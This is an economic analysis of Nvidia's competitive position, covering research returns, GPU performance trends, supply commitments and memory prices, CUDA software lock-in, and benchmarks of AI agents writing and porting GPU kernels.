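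Nvidia is more likely to be short of chip designers and foundry time than of money. If experienced engineers are scarce, part of any budget increase goes to higher salaries for them, and the company's research grows by less than its reported spending.

### Diminishing returns

The best-known evidence that research gets harder comes from chips. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) examined Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. They divided the total research spending of semiconductor companies and equipment makers by the wages of skilled workers to estimate how many researchers the money could hire. From the early 1970s to 2014, that number rose 18-fold, while the transistor count kept growing by about 35% a year. Each researcher's contribution to the growth rate therefore fell by nearly 7% a year, halving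 about every ten years.

This means that an industry has to keep increasing its research just to improve at a steady rate. Each researcher produces less progress than in the past, but in this method, progress in any one year is proportional to research effort, so 10% more researchers still produce 10% more progress that year.

Moore's law is about transistor density, but customers buy AI chips for their computing performance. Del Sozzo and colleagues collected the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs from the mid-2000s to 2025 and fitted a constant growth rate to each measure. Their main figures for 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in AI, and for other features are below. The two doubling times for value per dollar are calculated from their growth rates.

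| Measure | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit computing speed | 62.3% | 1.43 years |
| 32-bit computing speed | 51.4% | 1.67 years |
| Memory capacity | 23.4% | 3.29 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 22.6% | 3.41 years |
| Price at launch | 14.8% | 5.03 years |
| Power consumption | 4.6% | 15 years |
| 16-bit speed per dollar | 40.8% | 2.0 years |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 7.8% | 9.2 years |

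Processors' arithmetic speed has grown much faster than memory bandwidth, so they may spend more of their time waiting for data. Customers whose work depends on memory bandwidth have seen very little improvement per dollar. Further spending on arithmetic would do little for them, and the memory comes from outside suppliers.

These rates are lower than Nvidia's publicity implies. "Huang's law", a popular description of GPU progress, also counts gains from shortening numbers from 16 bits to 4. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this nearly doubles the apparent rate, and that numbers can't keep getting shorter. Their own figures measure only the peak speed of a single chip, but Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Photons = Tokens*, report that clusters of GPUs typically achieve only 45–55% of their theoretical speed. Nvidia can raise that percentage by improving software and networking,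 without changing the chip, but this could at most about double the useful output.

### What rivals can buy or copy

Research widens the technical lead only if rivals don't get the same improvement. In 2017 Nvidia introduced Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at a time. Together with built-in 16-bit arithmetic from a year earlier, they raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold. Nvidia's best GPU was then 5.1 times as fast as AMD's. AMD added similar circuits in 2020, and by 2025 its best GPU was 12% faster than Nvidia's. It also used 27% more power, so Nvidia kept a lead of about 13% in speed per watt.

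How Nvidia's chips compare with AMD's depends heavily on the kind of arithmetic. Nvidia's 2025 chip was about seven times as fast as AMD's at 32-bit arithmetic, while AMD's was 63 times as fast at the 64-bit arithmetic used in scientific simulations. Gaps this large mostly reflect decisions about what to put on the chip. The two companies are close on memory because both buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Del Sozzo and colleagues conclude that Nvidia's performance lead is narrowing, but not by enough to threaten its market position, and they attribute much of that position to its software.

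Nvidia's published specifications allow a rough split between progress in manufacturing and progress in design. Its B200 (2024) does 16-bit arithmetic about 18 times as fast as its V100 (2017), which already had Tensor Cores. The B200 also has about ten times as many transistors. TSMC's newer processes account for roughly a factor of five of that increase, and Nvidia got the other factor of two by joining two pieces of silicon. Each transistor therefore does about 1.8 times as much arithmetic per second, partly because the transistors themselves are faster. It would take about five successive gains of 1.8 times to reach the full 18, so better design accounts for only around a fifth of the progress.

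AMD, Google and Broadcom can use TSMC's processes too. Nvidia may get them earlier, or in a version adapted to its chips, but most of the improvement isn't exclusive to it. So extra research spending seems to add little to Nvidia's lead. Suppose Nvidia permanently raised its research spending by 10% and progress rose in proportion, so that computing per dollar improved by 45% a year instead of 41%. After two years, its chips would offer about 6% more computing per dollar than they otherwise would. If only a fifth of progress comes from Nvidia's own designs, the gain is closer to 1%.

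On that estimate, λ (the gain in the technical lead for each 1% more research) is about 0.1, compared with 0.5 in the earlier example. If ρ is also set to 0.5, the loop gain at Nvidia's present market share falls from 0.35 to about 0.04. The estimate is probably too low, because it ignores software, networking and rack design, where Nvidia does a lot of its research. But the true value would have to be many times higher for research to sustain a strong loop by itself.

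### Competing with chips already sold

Nvidia's older chips also compete with its new ones. A customer who already owns a working GPU pays only to run it. Nvidia's B300 uses up to 1,100 watts, which costs around $700 a year at US industrial electricity prices of 7 to 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. A replacement costs tens of thousands of dollars, so Nvidia can sell one only if it is much better than the chip the customer already has.

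Better software makes this harder, because it often improves old chips too. Litowitz and colleagues report that the price of a fixed level of AI performance fell a thousandfold between late 2021 and late 2024, from $60 to $0.06 per million tokens. Hardware improving at 41% a year would explain less than a threefold fall over those three years. Most of the rest came from smaller models, more efficient software and lower prices. Owners of older GPUs can use many of the software improvements without buying anything.

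A shortage of electricity gives data centres a reason to replace old chips that still work. The 16-bit speed per watt of Nvidia's best GPUs has grown by about 55% a year, so a new chip is nearly six times as efficient as one from four years earlier. A data centre that cannot get more power can therefore increase its output several times over by replacing its old chips.

Goettler and Gordon built this kind of competition into their model of Intel and AMD. The two companies choose prices and research spending while looking ahead, and consumers decide whether to upgrade now or wait for something better and cheaper. Goettler and Gordon fitted the model to data from 1993 to 2004, then calculated what would have happened without AMD. The 4.2% increase cited above is in the rate of improvement, so quality that had been improving by 40% a year would have improved by about 42%. Consumers would have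 been $12 billion a year worse off because of higher prices.

The result supports one part of the profit loop, since without competition Intel would have earned more from each improvement and done more research. But the effect is small for such a drastic change, and it may reverse in a market growing as fast as the one for AI chips. Most buyers of these chips now want additional capacity, so old chips take few sales from new ones. If growth slows and replacements make up more of its sales, Nvidia will need to keep improving its products even if its rivals fall behind.

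### AI that helps design chips

AI could make research more productive, in which case the past would be a poor guide to λ. Chip design suits AI quite well, because much of the work is writing and checking code. Google DeepMind reported in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) that its coding system had found unnecessary bits in a circuit for matrix multiplication, and that Google was building the simplified circuit into an upcoming TPU. However, ordinary design software also caught that inefficiency at a later stage, so the example shows that AI can do useful design work, but not that the gain is large.

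Nvidia's spending on research computing rose 127% in 2026, the clearest sign of change that year. Nvidia doesn't disclose how much of this computing helps to design chips. It also trains its own AI models, including the Nemotron language models and Cosmos models for robotics, which takes a great deal of computing.

AI will shorten some stages of chip development more than others. Suppose a chip takes 15 months to design and check and another nine to manufacture and test. If AI halves the design and checking time, the total falls from 24 months to 16.5, a reduction of less than a third. To get below nine months, a company would also need to speed up manufacturing or testing.

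Rivals will have many of the same tools. Nvidia expanded a partnership with Synopsys on engineering and design in the quarter to January 2026, but Synopsys also sells chip-design software to Nvidia's competitors. Google has its own AI models, and AMD can pay for access to any of the leading ones.

AI's effect on Nvidia's lead depends largely on whether it makes chip design cheaper or more dependent on computing power. If AI halved the cost of designing a competitive chip, AMD would save about 12% of its revenue on the 2025 figures and Nvidia about 4%, so AMD would gain more relative to its size. Customers could also justify custom chips at lower volumes. If better designs instead require ever more computing, Nvidia would benefit from having more money than AMD and from being able to equip its own laboratories with its chips at cost. It would have no such cost advantage over Google, which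 can do the same with its TPUs.

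## From profit to reserved capacity: supply commitments and suppliers' prices

An extra batch of memory can affect sales within months, whereas research takes years. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* that Nvidia has raised its forecast of revenue growth in fiscal 2028 from 70% to 75%. Customers' forecasts in August pointed to a doubling, but Nvidia could not get enough components to meet them. While the shortage lasts, Nvidia can sell almost anything it can build. At a gross margin of 72.5%, an extra $1 billion spent on production brings in about $3.6 billion of revenue.

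Research offers a far lower return. But spending more on capacity does not quickly produce more of it, and in the meantime can simply raise the price of existing capacity.

### How a chip designer reserves capacity

A chip designer starts by telling its suppliers what it plans to build and in what numbers. It does this years ahead because new production lines take a long time to install. Huang told investors in August that the growth figures they were hearing matched what Nvidia had told its suppliers.

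A forecast does not oblige a customer to buy, so a supplier that builds a factory based on one takes all the risk. When supply is short, suppliers can insist on a binding promise instead, such as a take-or-pay contract, under which the customer pays for an agreed volume whether or not it takes delivery. Micron, one of the three main memory makers, says in Platform Aeronaut's *MU 3Q26 transcript* that its contracts typically run for five years, from 2026 to the end of 2030, with binding volumes. The largest contracts generally also cap the price of existing products.

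The supplier may also want money up front. Micron's contracts guarantee it at least $100 billion in revenue, according to S&P Global (2026), and its customers have backed them with about $18 billion in cash deposits and $4 billion in letters of credit, which are banks' promises to pay if the customers don't. The deposits are unrestricted, so Micron can use them to build factories.

A designer can also help to pay for a particular expansion. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners to Support AI Infrastructure Buildout*, a reprint of a company announcement from November 2026, gives several examples:

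- Amkor is expanding advanced packaging in Arizona and South Korea under agreements with Nvidia worth nearly $3 billion, which include prepayments.
- Kinsus, a Taiwanese maker of substrates (the layered boards that chip modules sit on), plans to expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia by more than 3.5 times. Production should start in the second half of 2027, and the full capacity should be ready in the third quarter of 2028.
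- SPIL, a packaging company, will add dedicated lines in Taiwan by mid-2029 with several billion dollars from Nvidia.

Spending adds capacity slowly. Much of what Nvidia agreed to pay for this autumn will not help it ship more chips until 2028 or 2029.

Nvidia also has to reserve every part in matching quantities. If it has a million processors but memory for only 800,000, it can sell only 800,000 modules until it gets more memory. This helps explain why it signed agreements with six suppliers in October, covering substrates, packaging, testing and optical components. Uko (2026), in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*, describes Nvidia as reserving capacity at nearly every stage of production through 2028.

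### From $50 billion to $390 billion

NVIDIA (2025) reported supply commitments of $50.3 billion at the end of October 2025. They had risen 63% in three months, according to Alpha Spread's *NVIDIA Corp*. The figures for April and July 2026 come from NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*, and the October 2026 figure comes from 박 (2026), *엔비디아도 못 피한 메모리값 급등…삼성·하이닉스 협상력 강화*. The last column divides each total by the cost of making Nvidia's products that quarter.

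| End of | Supply commitments | Production cost in the quarter | Quarters of cost covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50.3bn | $15.2bn | 3.3 |
| April 2026 | $119bn | $20.5bn | 5.8 |
| July 2026 | $279bn | $24.1bn | 11.6 |
| October 2026 | $390bn | $29.2bn | 13.4 |

Commitments grew nearly eightfold in a year in which revenue doubled. Nvidia attributes most of the increase in each of the last two quarters to memory. (Its commitments to customers are separate, and bring the total to $540 billion, according to Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.)

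Some of the eightfold rise in Nvidia's commitments comes from higher prices and longer contracts rather than from reserving more components. Nvidia must now commit more money for the same number of memory chips. Hardware Compass' *Többéves memóriaszerződéseket kötött az NVIDIA* (2026), citing Edgewater Research, reports that Samsung and SK hynix have replaced one-year contracts with terms of three to five years. A customer that moves from a one-year contract to a three-year one triples its commitments without getting more chips per year.

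The payment schedule fits this explanation. Of the $279 billion in commitments in July, $92 billion was due by January 2027, $87 billion in fiscal 2028, $88 billion in fiscal 2029 and only $12 billion after that. A company that expects to grow by 75% would normally have placed more firm orders for next year than for the year after, so the nearly equal amounts for fiscal 2028 and 2029 probably come from multi-year memory contracts.

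The $92 billion is also more than Nvidia needs for the chips it sells in those six months. Production cost $29 billion in the October quarter and should cost about $37 billion in the current one, or about $66 billion in total. The remaining $26 billion or so presumably pays for components and capacity that Nvidia will use later.

### What reservations do to rivals

TSMC and the memory makers do not publish how much of their scarce output each customer takes. In July 2025, Morgan Stanley analysts expected Nvidia to use about 60% of the world's 2026 capacity for CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging method and the most widely used one for AI chips. They expected Broadcom to use about 15% and AMD about 11%. For HBM, each company's share of the computing capacity shipped is a very rough guide to its share of the memory, because chips differ in how much memory they carry. By Epoch AI's measure, Nvidia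 shipped about two-thirds of total computing capacity in late 2025 and Google a little over a fifth.

Reserving capacity affects rivals most directly by limiting how many chips they can build. Suppose memory makers can supply enough HBM for ten million accelerators and Nvidia has reserved enough for seven million. Its rivals can then build at most three million between them, however good their designs are. Nvidia would keep 70% of the market even if most customers preferred another chip. But Nvidia can only get memory for another million by persuading suppliers to break contracts or turn down other customers, and each further million would be harder to get. The capacity channel therefore levels off much as the research channel does.

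Reservations can also hurt rivals by raising suppliers' prices. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a firm can profit from making an input more expensive for everyone, itself included, if the price of the final product rises by more than the firm's own average cost. The firm doesn't have to sell at a loss first, as it would in a price war.

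Nvidia's high margin makes it less vulnerable to rising memory prices. In the earlier example, Nvidia sold a chip for $40,000 that cost $10,000 to make. Suppose a rival's chip costs the same to make but sells for $20,000, and memory becomes $1,500 more expensive per chip. Nvidia's gross profit per chip falls by 5%, from $30,000 to $28,500, while the rival's falls by 15%, from $10,000 to $8,500. If the rival responds by raising its price or making fewer chips, Nvidia can charge more too.

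Deposits favour Nvidia even more strongly. Micron's customers have put up about 22% of the value they guaranteed. On the same terms, a company that wanted to reserve $20 billion of memory would have to provide $4.4 billion in cash and bank guarantees. That is more than AMD's entire operating income in the third quarter, which was $2.8 billion, but only about 6% of one quarter's operating income for Nvidia. Past profits therefore give Nvidia an advantage in reserving memory that AMD would struggle to match, whereas money seemed to matter much less in research.

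Google and Amazon can afford deposits of this size, and higher memory prices barely reduce their incentive to make their own chips. In the earlier example, Google saved $25,000 on each chip. If memory adds $1,500 to the cost of its own chip and Nvidia doesn't raise prices, Google still saves $23,500. Only a shortage of memory or packaging would limit its production.

A company that can't meet demand would reserve supplies early even if it had no competitors, so Nvidia could be doing this without trying to exclude anyone. The effect on rivals depends on what the money pays for. New lines at Kinsus or SPIL add to the world's capacity and take nothing directly from rivals, although they may compete with other expansions for equipment and skilled staff. Outbidding AMD for memory that already exists would leave AMD with less.

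### Why suppliers keep other customers

A memory maker that sold everything to Nvidia would have no other buyer to turn to when negotiating prices, and it would depend on Nvidia's design decisions. Hardware Compass reports that Nvidia slightly lowered its forecast of the memory it would need for Rubin chips, even while signing longer contracts. *엔비디아 컨콜서 삼성·SK·LG·현대차 언급…韓 기업 존재감 커져* (권, 2026) suggests that Nvidia could respond to high memory costs by changing how much HBM it puts in each product. A supplier with several large customers can sell the unwanted memory to someone else.

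Micron seems to be spreading its sales deliberately. The 16 agreements it had signed by June covered only about 20% of its expected output of DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM. Four of the customers are very large, three are medium-sized, and the rest are smaller companies in the car industry. Micron eventually expects about half or more of its revenue to come from agreements like these, which would still leave a good deal of output for other buyers.

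Nvidia, too, avoids relying on one supplier and buys from all three memory makers. Samsung began mass production of HBM4, the latest generation, in February 2026, and SK hynix began large shipments in the second quarter. 권 expects supply competition between them to intensify. That should help Nvidia in negotiations once memory supply meets demand, but for now all three makers can sell everything they produce.

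High prices also give suppliers the money and the motive to expand. Micron planned to invest about $27 billion in fiscal 2026, according to moomoo's *Micron Q3 FY2026 earnings conference call*. AMD, Google and Broadcom can also buy memory from the new factories, except where a contract reserves the output. Some of what Nvidia pays for memory today will therefore help end the shortage that makes its reservations valuable.

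### How much profit the suppliers take

Nvidia's gross margin has stayed close to 75% for most of the past year. The company forecasts 71% to 72% for the current quarter. At the middle of that range, gross profit on the expected $130 billion of revenue would be about $4.4 billion lower than at the October quarter's margin of 74.9%.

Kress first gave this forecast on the August call and attributed it to "extreme pricing conditions in memory". Prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and were "headed even higher into next year". Kress did not say how many points of margin were due to memory. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, points out that Nvidia is selling more complete racks, which combine parts with different cost structures, so a change in the product mix may also affect the margin.

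Memory prices could plausibly account for the whole fall in gross margin. Nvidia's production costs were about $25.10 per $100 of sales in the October quarter, and the forecast implies $28.50, about 14% more. If memory made up a third of those costs, a 40% rise in its price would explain roughly the whole increase.

Nvidia plans to pass the increase on to its customers, but 박 explains that it is hard to apply higher prices to orders they have already agreed, so Nvidia has to absorb the cost for now. New prices take effect in the first quarter of fiscal 2028, which begins on 1 February 2027, and Nvidia expects a margin of 72% to 73% for the full year.

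Before the latest results, 三立新聞網's *黃仁勳官宣外遇有影響？* (2026) reported that Nvidia was expected to raise prices by 15% next year. If production costs stayed at $28.50, selling the same products for $115 instead of $100 would return the margin to 75%. Nvidia forecasts a lower margin, which suggests that costs will keep rising, by about another 11% on these figures, or that many orders will still be filled at the old prices.

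Suppliers now take a noticeable part of Nvidia's growth. Between the July and October quarters, Nvidia's revenue rose by $19.6 billion and its operating income by $13.8 billion, so it kept 70 cents of each extra dollar. The forecast for the current quarter implies that it will keep only 31 cents. If its gross margin stayed at the October quarter's level, it would keep about 62 cents. Higher production costs therefore explain most of the drop, and higher operating expenses explain the rest. Operating income should still rise, from $77.5 billion to about $82 billion.

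Memory makers' margins have risen steeply. In June, Micron forecast a gross margin of about 86% for its following quarter, on revenue of $50 billion. A year earlier its margin was about 45%. The forecast is higher than Nvidia's gross margin, even though memory is fairly standardised and Nvidia's chips are not. TSMC's gross margin rose much less, from 53% in early 2024 to about 60% in the second half of 2025. TSMC is at least as hard to replace as any memory maker, so the difference probably reflects how it sets prices. Memory prices swing sharply with supply and demand, while TSMC tends to change its prices gradually.

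Kress argued that the memory shortage comes from the same surge in demand that drives Nvidia's growth, and so has an offsetting benefit. That is true of Nvidia's total profit, which continues to rise, but it also means that suppliers can charge most when Nvidia earns most. If Nvidia uses extra profit to bid for more memory before anyone can produce more, much of the money goes to Samsung, SK hynix and Micron.

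### If sales fall short

Reserved capacity is valuable in a shortage but expensive in a glut. Nvidia's plan for fiscal 2028 shows the amounts involved. Revenue should reach about $424 billion in fiscal 2027, and growth of 75% would raise it to roughly $740 billion. At a 73% margin, production would cost $200 billion. Suppose Nvidia has committed in advance to buying all of that production, spends another $50 billion on research and overheads, and then sells 30% fewer chips than planned at the planned price.

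| | Plan | 30% shortfall, unsold stock keeps its value | 30% shortfall, unsold stock becomes worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $740bn | $518bn | $518bn |
| Cost of products sold | $200bn | $140bn | $140bn |
| Write-off of unsold stock | – | – | $60bn |
| Gross margin | 73% | 73% | 61% |
| Operating income | $490bn | $328bn | $268bn |
| Cash generated before tax | $490bn | $268bn | $268bn |

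Cash falls by 45% either way, because Nvidia has to pay for the $60 billion of components it can't sell. Whether the gross margin also falls depends on what those components are worth afterwards. Nvidia could use standard memory in next year's products, but parts made for one generation of chips lose their value quickly because a new generation arrives every year.

Nvidia would remain very profitable even in the worst column. Its revenue would be 22% higher than in fiscal 2027, while its operating income would be slightly lower than the roughly $277 billion it is on course to earn this year. A second bad year would hurt more, since Nvidia has also promised to buy at least $88 billion of supplies in fiscal 2029.

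The example probably overstates the risk for the first year. As of July, Nvidia had committed to $87 billion of purchases for fiscal 2028, well below the $140 billion it would need even after the shortfall. The total would approach $200 billion only if the next quarter's $111 billion increase were also entirely for that year. With less of its supply committed, Nvidia could cut its other orders, though it might still have too much memory, which makes up most of the recent increase.

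If customers really want twice as much as they bought in fiscal 2027, their orders would also have to come in 39% below that level before Nvidia's sales fell 30% short of plan. But customers in a shortage often order more than they need, or place the same order with several suppliers, hoping to get a bigger allocation. Those orders can disappear quickly once supply improves.

A memory glut could turn Nvidia's cost advantage into a disadvantage. Suppose each chip uses $4,500 of memory and the market price halves. A rival that buys without a long contract would save $2,250 per chip, while Nvidia would save nothing on the volume it has contracted for unless its contracts let the price fall too. AMD expects memory prices to stabilise only in 2028, according to Hardware Compass, and Nvidia's largest commitments run until January 2029.

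Nvidia has had to write off inventory before. In the quarter to April 2025, it took a $4.5 billion charge on the H20, a chip designed for China, after new US export rules blocked its sale. The charge equaled about 10% of the quarter's revenue. Without it, gross margin would have been about 71% instead of 60.5%. Nvidia recovered only $180 million of the charge in the following quarter.

The charges Nvidia took in 2022 are a closer parallel, because they followed a fall in demand. Sales of gaming graphics cards collapsed after the pandemic boom, and in the quarter to July 2022 Nvidia wrote off more than $1.2 billion for stock it held and components it had promised to buy. The charges equalled about 18% of that quarter's revenue, and gross margin fell to 43.5% from 65.5% the quarter before. Two quarters later it was back above 60%.

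## From profit to software lock-in: CUDA and the cost of switching

Nvidia's unsold components lose value within a year or two. Software lasts longer, and the same code can help sell several generations of chips. Nvidia released CUDA in 2007, and developers have since written so much software for it that a company switching to another vendor's chips may have to replace or rework much of its own software.

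### What CUDA consists of

Programmers call the small programs that run on an accelerator kernels. One kernel might multiply two grids of numbers, and another might rescale the result. CUDA provides what a programmer needs to write and run them:

- a language, which is C++ with additions for dividing work among thousands of threads;
- a compiler, which turns that code into instructions for a particular Nvidia chip;
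- libraries of ready-made kernels, such as cuBLAS for matrix multiplication, cuDNN for neural networks and NCCL for communication between GPUs;
- tools for finding errors and measuring where a kernel loses time.

Most AI developers work in a framework such as PyTorch, which calls the libraries for them, so they never write a kernel. Nvidia gives CUDA away and makes its money from the chips.

Developers prefer to write for the chips that most people use, and buyers prefer the chips with the most software. Economists call this a network effect. They distinguish it from a switching cost, which is the money, time and risk involved in moving to another supplier. Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, treat the two together because both tie buyers to earlier choices. Switching costs give a seller power over its existing customers, and network effects extend that power to new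 customers, who have no old code to rewrite but want to use what others have written.

Sellers know this, so they compete hard for customers who are not yet locked in, for example with low introductory prices. Farrell and Klemperer accept that this early competition can make up for weak competition later, but they conclude that lock-in more often softens competition and magnifies the established firm's advantage. When network effects are strong, small events can decide the early contest. The market then tips towards one platform, and newcomers find it hard to enter. Expectations help to keep it there, because if every developer expects the others to stay with CUDA, each has a good reason to stay, even if all of them would be better off moving together.

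The AI chip market only partly fits this account, because a few buyers are large enough to leave CUDA on their own. Google, for example, could build its own software for TPUs without waiting for others to switch.

### Moving a model to another chip

A company that trains a language model on Nvidia GPUs depends on several layers of software, and each has a counterpart elsewhere.

| Layer | Nvidia | AMD | Google's TPUs |
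|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch, JAX | PyTorch, JAX | JAX, PyTorch |
| Mathematical kernels | cuBLAS, cuDNN | rocBLAS, MIOpen | Mostly generated by the XLA compiler |
| Communication between chips | NCCL | RCCL | XLA |
| Languages for custom kernels | CUDA, Triton | HIP, Triton | Pallas |

(AMD's software as a whole is called ROCm.)

The top layer usually needs the fewest changes. AMD's version of PyTorch accepts commands that mention CUDA, so many programs start without any editing. TPUs need more care because PyTorch/XLA, the older way of running PyTorch on them, records a training step and then compiles it as a whole. *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents* (Sun, Uchôa and Assunção, 2026) describes two ways this can go wrong without an error message. An unsupported operation may run on the ordinary processor instead of the TPU, and data that changes shape can make the compiler start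 over repeatedly. PyTorch/XLA's successor, TorchTPU, normally runs operations one at a time, as PyTorch does on a GPU.

PyTorch breaks a model into basic operations, of which it has more than 900. The new chip needs a fast kernel for each operation the model uses. The chip's maker usually supplies kernels for the common operations.

Hand-tuned kernels take the most work to port. As *Kaizen* (2026) explains, a programmer has to translate how the kernel divides its work among threads, manages memory and makes threads wait for one another. AMD designed HIP to resemble CUDA, so much of the code converts easily. But Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, and AMD's data-centre GPUs in groups of 64. A kernel that assumes groups of 32 may give wrong answers or run slowly on an AMD chip.

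The company must then check that the model still behaves as before. In one of the migrations that Sun and colleagues studied, a program ran on four TPU chips without error, but the model's accuracy fell from 86.53% to 84.89%. A library was limiting the size of each chip's updates before averaging them, which changed the training. Few research projects have tests that could catch such a fault, and only seven of the 148 that Sun and colleagues collected came with any tests.

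### Why large buyers are harder to lock in

Most of this work costs about the same no matter how many chips the software runs on. The table compares three hypothetical companies that each buy chips for three years and pay $500,000 a year per engineer. In this example, the alternative chips are just as good once the software works.

| | Small firm | Mid-sized firm | Hyperscaler |
|---|---|---|---|
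| Chips bought each year | $10m | $200m | $10bn |
| Engineers for the move, for one year | 10 | 60 | 400 |
| Engineers for upkeep, every year | 4 | 30 | 200 |
| Software cost over three years | $11m | $75m | $500m |
| Discount on chips needed to break even | 37% | 12.5% | 1.7% |

To switch, the hyperscaler needs 40 to 50 times as many engineers as the small firm, but it buys 1,000 times as many chips. A 2% discount from a rival would therefore be enough to persuade it, whereas Nvidia could charge the small firm almost 60% more than a rival does and still keep its business. The small firm may employ no kernel programmers today, because Nvidia's libraries provide everything it needs.

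Large buyers also gain more from tuning their software. If engineers make the software on $10 billion of chips run 5% faster, the company gets as much extra computing as it would from another $500 million of chips. For a small firm with $10 million of chips, the same improvement is worth $500,000, which is one engineer's pay.

In the October quarter, hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products and everyone else bought $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer. Sales to the second group rose 195% in a year, which implies growth of about 71% for hyperscalers. Nvidia's sales are therefore growing faster among customers who are, on average, more locked in. But the second group also includes specialised cloud companies that rent chips to AI labs, whose excellent engineers may make switching easier.

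Hyperscalers aren't entirely free to leave Nvidia either, because they buy many GPUs to rent out. Amazon can rewrite its own programs for its own chips, but not those of its customers. As long as thousands of small companies want to rent Nvidia GPUs, Amazon has to buy some.

### Why the network effect flattens

New software makes CUDA more useful only if it does something existing software doesn't. Suppose a company needs 20 different programs, and each has the same independent chance of running well on a given chip. If that chance is 90%, the chance that all 20 run well is 12%. Raising the chance for each program to 98% raises the chance for all 20 to 67%, and raising it to 99.9% brings the chance for all 20 to 98%.

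A rival whose software is 90% complete is thus still unattractive to most buyers, which helps explain why CUDA has kept its advantage for so long. But if Nvidia's software is already 99.9% complete, finishing it would make it usable for only another 2% of buyers, while a rival that improves from 98% to 99.9% becomes usable for another 31%. From then on, the gap depends much more on rivals' improvements than on Nvidia's.

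New kinds of model slow this process down. *AutoKernel* (2026) lists four techniques, including rotary position embeddings (a way of telling a model each word's position), that companies used in finished products before cuBLAS or cuDNN had dedicated support for them. Researchers who work on Nvidia GPUs tend to write the first kernels for a new technique in CUDA. This gives Nvidia a head start of perhaps some months each time, but the head start doesn't grow from one technique to the next.

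Extra profit has only a limited effect on CUDA's lock-in. Nvidia can hire more library engineers, but outsiders wrote much of the software that makes CUDA attractive, and they did so because it already had users. Most AI developers already use Nvidia's chips, so there are few left to attract. Lock-in probably does more to protect Nvidia's existing profit than to turn that profit into growth.

### What rival software and AI can do now

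Willison lists the tools that Emanuel saw as a threat to CUDA in January 2025. The two that matter most in data centres are Triton, a language for writing kernels without CUDA, and JAX, a Google framework that runs on both GPUs and TPUs. Emanuel also expected language models to help with porting code.

At that time, AI models wrote kernels badly. *KernelBench*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, tested whether they could write faster kernels for 250 PyTorch tasks, and found that the best models matched PyTorch's speed in fewer than 20% of cases. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, trying many versions in parallel, produced a kernel for one standard step that ran 4.8 times as fast as PyTorch's, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated CUDA kernels outperform PyTorch in several GPU-heavy machine learning benchmarks*.

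In *KernelGenBench*, Zang, Tao and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test, asking AI agents to write Triton replacements for 210 operations on an Nvidia A100, with 30 minutes for each. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did best with the model Claude Opus 4.6, and got 87% right. The speeds below cover only the correct kernels.

| Existing kernels | Replacements that were correct | Speed compared with the original |
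|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's basic operations | 92% | 0.86× |
| vLLM, a program for running language models | 68% | 1.02× |
| Nvidia's cuBLAS library | 94% | 0.51× |

The agent could nearly always write a working substitute for cuBLAS, but the substitute ran at half the speed. Nvidia's engineers have tuned matrix multiplication for many years. Newer and more specialised kernels have had less attention, and on these the agent kept up with human experts whenever its code worked.

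Agents with more time have gone further. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* by Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), agents wrote a kernel for the mixture-of-experts layer, an important part of many large language models. On Nvidia's B200, it ran 1.71 times as fast as the version in FlashInfer, an established library. No person wrote any of the CUDA code.

Human expertise still helped the newest models in October 2026. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *D2K-Bench*, gave 26 difficult kernel-writing tasks to GPT-6 Astra and two other leading models, which solved all of them. When the researchers added written advice on how experts design such kernels, but not the experts' code, the models' kernels ran 47% faster on average.

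Kernels that spread work over several GPUs were harder. Together AI's *ParallelKernelBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved 28 of 87 such problems on the first attempt and 36 within three. Newer models would probably do better. A large speedup can also mislead, because the faster kernel may still be far slower than the hardware allows. One AI-written kernel in Together AI's test took 88 microseconds, compared with 321 for the standard program, but the theoretical minimum was 5. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *SOL-ExecBench* by comparing kernels with the limits of the hardware.

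Better kernels for Nvidia's GPUs make those GPUs more attractive, so most of these results don't make it easier for customers to switch to other chips. The evidence from other chips is more mixed.

How well AI models write code for AMD's chips depends heavily on the code they start from. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) found that GPT-5, a model from 2025, translated PyTorch operations into correct HIP kernels only 24% of the time. When it had a HIP kernel to improve, 87% of its results were correct. In *AgentKernelArena*, Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) describe AMD's own test of 44 tasks on its MI300X. AMD's specialised agent made 20 existing HIP kernels nine times as fast on average, but it sped up four tasks from a mature AMD library by only 20%. The 20 kernels probably had a lot of room for improvement. Neither test compares an AMD chip with an Nvidia one, so the results show that AMD's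 software is improving but not how far it still trails CUDA.

A shared language does not guarantee portability. Zang and colleagues had one kernel-writing agent write the same 110 operations in Triton for chips from several makers. It got 87% right on Nvidia's chips and 25% on chips from Iluvatar CoreX, a Chinese company.

In the most complete test of moving whole programs, Sun and colleagues had Claude Code, with the newer Claude Opus 5.5, move ten small PyTorch research projects from an Nvidia L4 to Google's TPUs. Eight kept the behaviour that mattered to the project. The agent's work cost between $2 and $23 per project, and people had to step in 2.4 times on average. Of 70 runs, 53 failed, and 26 of those failures produced no error message. A finished training run cost 0.47 to 3.6 times as much on the TPU as on the GPU. For one project, training with TorchTPU was 1.86 times as fast as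 on the L4 and cost 25% less.

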